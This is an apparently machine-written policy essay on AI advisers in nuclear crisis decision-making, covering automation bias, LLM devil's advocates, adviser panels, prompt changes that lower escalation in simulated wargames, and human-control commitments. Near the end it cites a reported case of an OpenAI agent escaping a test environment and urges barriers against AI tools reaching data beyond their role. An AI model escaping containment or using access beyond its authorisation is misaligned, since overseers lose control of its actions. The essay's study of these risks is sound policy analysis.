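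Making a leader generally more resistant to AI advice helps only if the AI is usually wrong when they disagree. Suppose they disagree 100 times over whether an adversary is bluffing, and the AI is right 60 times. A leader who can't tell good advice from bad and follows the AI 70 times will be right about 54 times. If recording a judgement makes him more stubborn, so that he follows the AI only 30 times, he will be right about 46 times. If the AI is right only 40 times, the two results are reversed.

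People are probably less willing to adopt an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people first gave a different answer from the AI's. Each extra unit of confidence in the first answer multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, which would reduce an even chance of switching to about 37 per cent. The officials in Friedman's surveys were much too sure of themselves, so those who most need correction may be the least likely to accept it.

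Leaders can reduce this drawback by recording a probability and their reasons instead of a verdict. It is easier to revise an estimate from 30 to 45 per cent than to withdraw a statement that the adversary is bluffing. The record also preserves an estimate that the AI has not influenced, which staff can average with the AI's own. If every adviser privately writes down an estimate before a meeting, the leader can see how far they disagree before the first confident speaker persuades the others. In a fast crisis, though, new reports arrive every hour, and people will not write a new estimate before reading each one.

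### A machine that argues back

To prevent groupthink, governments and companies have long asked one member of a group to act as devil's advocate and argue against the view the others share. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviews why this often disappoints. The chosen person may not believe the objections, may be shunned for challenging powerful colleagues, and cannot speak for members who keep their doubts to themselves.

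In an experiment with 24 groups, three people in each group played senior colleagues and one played a junior who disagreed with them. After every eight messages, a language model posted a counterargument, usually as a question. This made the atmosphere more open and the participants more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send objections to the model privately, and it would reword them and post them as its own. Juniors contributed more in this version but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the designers had expected that hiding the source of dissent would protect them.

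An earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), suggests that a machine's objections can help people who disagree with their group feel less alone. One junior participant said afterwards that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Others doubted that the effort was worthwhile if the decision came out the same, and the researchers warn that too many objections could overload a group. In a crisis, a leader might respond by switching the system off early on.

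Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether groups made better decisions with a language model facilitating. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could be sure of the best candidate only by combining what they knew. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the discussion and could summarise what people had said, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings.

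With the model's help, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without it. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can improve a group's judgement without supplying an answer. The finding is relevant to judging an adversary's intentions because government departments also hold different pieces of information, as Perroots's ill-informed decision in 1983 showed.

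The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, since almost every group with a model also received summaries. Cabinets may also be harder to help than these groups. Each group's three members started with facts that pointed to different candidates, so they had something to argue about, whereas ministers who share a mistaken picture of an adversary may all start out favouring the same wrong answer. Groups with the model were also more likely to vote unanimously. That is welcome when the members' combined facts are enough to settle the question, but it could produce false certainty when only the adversary knows the decisive fact. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether the method works where there is no decisive fact to bring out.

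The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board did not want more dissent for its own sake, and thought an intelligence estimate should not come from a "governmental debating society" in which rival agencies show off their skill at advocacy. An AI adviser instructed to object has a related weakness, because it will object to a correct reading as readily as to a mistaken one. Its objection is therefore not evidence that the group is wrong. Leaders have to judge whether the argument is good, and they may stop trying once they know an objection always comes.

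An AI could instead argue the adversary's case, for instance by explaining how a planned alert would look to the adversary's government. This addresses mirror-imaging more directly than general criticism does, but none of these experiments tested it. It could also backfire, since taking a rival's perspective made many people in Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's surveys more willing to escalate. Asking for two accounts, one of a frightened adversary and one of an opportunistic one, would make it harder for the leader to mistake either for the adversary's actual thinking. Each account should cite the reports behind it, so that the leader can see which parts rest on evidence and which the AI invented.

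### Separate sources, with a record of what they share

Several AI advisers may catch mistakes that one would miss, but only if they do not all make the same mistakes, and tests have found that current models often make the same ones. People also respond to how many advisers there are and how much they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right 70 per cent of the time.

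In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, small panels of AI advisers made people more accurate than a single adviser did, and larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on the panel when its members largely agreed. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. Three advisers may therefore be about as many as a leader can use. Tsuchiya and Baba designed their advisers to be equally accurate and to differ from case to case, but a government that buys three commercial chatbots can't assume either will be true of them.

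Giving the advisers different material is a more reliable way to make them differ, and it prevents double counting if someone records what each has read. Suppose a leader starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of attack. Two systems have read the same satellite images and intercepts, and each finds that they favour an attack by three to one. A third has read only diplomatic cables, which favour an attack by two to one. Without a record, the leader might multiply all three results and arrive at 67 per cent. A record would show that the first two systems used the same evidence, so the leader would count it once and arrive at 40 per cent.

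The record has to trace each report to its original source, because two cables from different embassies may quote the same informant, and a newspaper story may repeat a leak from one of the cables. KGB headquarters could not easily do this in the early 1980s. Software is well suited to the task, but agencies may refuse to reveal their sources to one another, even in a record that only machines read.

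A drawback of separation is that a system given only the cables will miss what cables and images together would reveal, and combining sources is one of the main reasons to use AI. A government could give one system everything and a second system only a restricted file, as a check. If the two disagree, analysts can look for the report that caused the difference.

### Signs that would change the assessment

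An estimate of 30 per cent is more useful if the leader also knows how much evidence supports it and what would change it. A 1983 review of intelligence failures recommended that every estimate end with a list of future signs that could change its main judgements, and the Board endorsed this. The American estimates of 1984 gave hardly any such signs, apart from vague references to a full mobilisation. The 1983 review also warned of "perseveration", in which a judgement made early in a crisis keeps shaping later ones after the evidence has changed.

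Writing the list in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward sign. Suppose advisers agree on Monday that they would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to 15 per cent if the adversary withdrew its field hospitals. If it withdraws them on Thursday, a hawk who calls this a trick has to explain why he did not think so on Monday. He may have a good reason, for example if the adversary has since learned about the list.

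A list of warning signs can also make things worse, as the KGB's did, because the more signs it includes, the more likely it is that at least one will appear by chance. If each of 20 signs independently has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a quiet week, at least one will appear in about 64 per cent of quiet weeks. A useful list therefore includes signs of peace as well as war, along with how often each appears when nothing is wrong. The signs that are hardest to fake deserve the most weight.

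Numbers and charts can inspire confidence even when they are meant to convey uncertainty. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop worried that leaders would treat a machine's likelihood estimate as objective truth, and that a low figure for the risk of war might tempt them into bolder moves. They also noticed that graphs and sliders made results seem more credible even though nobody could see the reasoning behind them. A display that shows a range, the number of past cases behind it and the two or three most important reports would give leaders something to question, but it would take longer to read than a single number.

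### Instructions and warnings built into the software

Users can also change how a model behaves through their instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested this by rerunning Rivera and colleagues' simulation, using a small model, Mistral-7B, to play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each version of the game ran ten times.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
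|---|---|
| Write privately about ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% |
| Lower the model's randomness almost to zero | 48% |
| Write privately about balancing aims against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Read a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |

Making the model work through the problem did far more to reduce its aggression than giving it facts about escalation. The study concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. It does show that a model's aggression in such games is easy to change, which weakens the claim that these systems are bound to push leaders towards war.

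But the scores measured what the simulated countries did, not how well they understood each other. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate might recommend restraint towards both a frightened neighbour and an actual aggressor. The study didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so it could not detect this error. It also used one small model from before the current generation.

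Lowering the randomness of a model's answers can hide its uncertainty about an adversary's intent. If a model would call a mobilisation a bluff in six runs out of ten and an attack in four, a less random setting might make it answer "bluff" nearly every time. The leader would then wrongly take the consistent answers as a sign of certainty. Staff who want to know how uncertain a model is should ask it the same question repeatedly at an ordinary randomness setting and report how often it gives each answer.

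The European Leadership Network, a group of former and serving European officials and experts, has tried warning decision-makers instead of instructing the model. At the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added fake videos, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation. In the third, the software also displayed warnings drawn from the network's Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework, a guide to how new technologies could distort nuclear decisions. Before each group discussed its choice, the warnings marked points where bias could enter, without recommending a course of action.

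Participants thought AI could either strengthen a bias or expose it. They trusted the software when it agreed with them ("It confirmed what we were already thinking") and tended to set it aside when it did not. Few groups described a point when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would detect its errors. Pogrebna and Paul publish no figures on whether the warnings improved decisions. Every group also saw the warnings last, after playing the same crisis twice, so even a clear improvement might have come from practice. A fair test would give the warnings to half the groups from the start and compare all the groups' estimates of the adversary's intentions with an answer fixed in advance.

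### Leaving questions of intent to people

A stricter approach would give AI narrow questions that suit it and leave problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent to people. *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends limiting the use of AI in decisions this way "to preserve human judgment". The brief notes that leaders turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary, but using it adds uncertainty about whether the AI has failed.

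Reserving the reading of intentions for people would prevent a machine's guess about a foreign leader from reaching a president as if it were a measurement. It would also make clear who is responsible for the judgement. But people read intentions badly, which is why the question of AI help arises. Reserving the task for them would protect their judgement from interference but wouldn't improve it. It would also rule out useful reminders that an adversary may be afraid, like the one a model wrote in Payne's tournament.

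Narrow questions are also hard to separate from questions about intent. If an AI summarises a hundred intercepted messages and describes the enemy as "preparing", it has already interpreted them, even though summarising looks like as narrow a task as counting the trucks near a border. To follow CSET's rule, agencies would have to check the wording of every summary as well as the questions people ask.

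The best argument for the rule is that no test has shown that AI can read secret intentions well. AI's good forecasting results are on public questions with clear answers. A government could therefore adopt the rule for now and allow one exception, in which people write their interpretation first and then ask the AI for evidence against it. That way, the AI would not set the starting point but could still help them find a mistake. If later tests show that AI reads intentions better than experts do, governments would have to decide how much accuracy they are willing to give up to keep the judgement human.

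### Why a person's approval is not enough

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could honour that agreement and still order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported that the adversary was about to attack. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that keeping a human in the decision process may not stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

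To correct an AI adviser, a person needs information from another source, time to compare it with the AI's advice, and enough authority to reject that advice. A president may have the authority but only a few minutes to decide, and a junior officer with more time may have little chance of being heard. If the same software wrote the summary, estimated the adversary's intent and ranked the options, neither of them has independent information to check it against.

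Training can help people use that opportunity. Chivvis and Kavanagh think policymakers' earlier experience with a system could decide whether it helps or harms them. They recommend hands-on practice that teaches users where a tool works well, where it fails and why, along with instruction on the systems adversaries use. CSET wants senior decision-makers to take part in developing and testing the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise a failure. Presidents and ministers rarely have time for this, and may leave office soon after training.

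The content of the training matters as much as whether it happens. A label alone swayed the West Point cadets, and the students stopped trusting their adviser altogether after a single false alarm. Exercises should therefore include cases where the machine is right and the officer is wrong, as well as the reverse, in roughly the proportions found in tests. An exercise made up entirely of machine errors would replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

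Official commitments mostly address automation bias through training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, commits its supporters to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no standard for how well the training must work.

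Governments could also agree on ways to give leaders more time, because people rely more on machines when they are rushed. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Nikita Gryazin welcomes the political momentum that the Rome Declaration gives to work on AI and nuclear weapons, but argues that its value depends on practical safeguards. He wants measures that restore time for nuclear decisions, because shorter warnings leave less time to verify a report or consult anyone. He also calls for barriers that stop AI tools from accessing data and functions outside their authorised role, and cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment.

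Governments could make their promises of human control easier to check by committing to particular procedures, since nobody can inspect a leader's mind to see whether a person was in control. An inspector or a parliamentary committee could check whether advisers recorded their own estimates before seeing the AI's, whether the leader received more than one interpretation, and whether anyone kept a list of the reports fed into each system.
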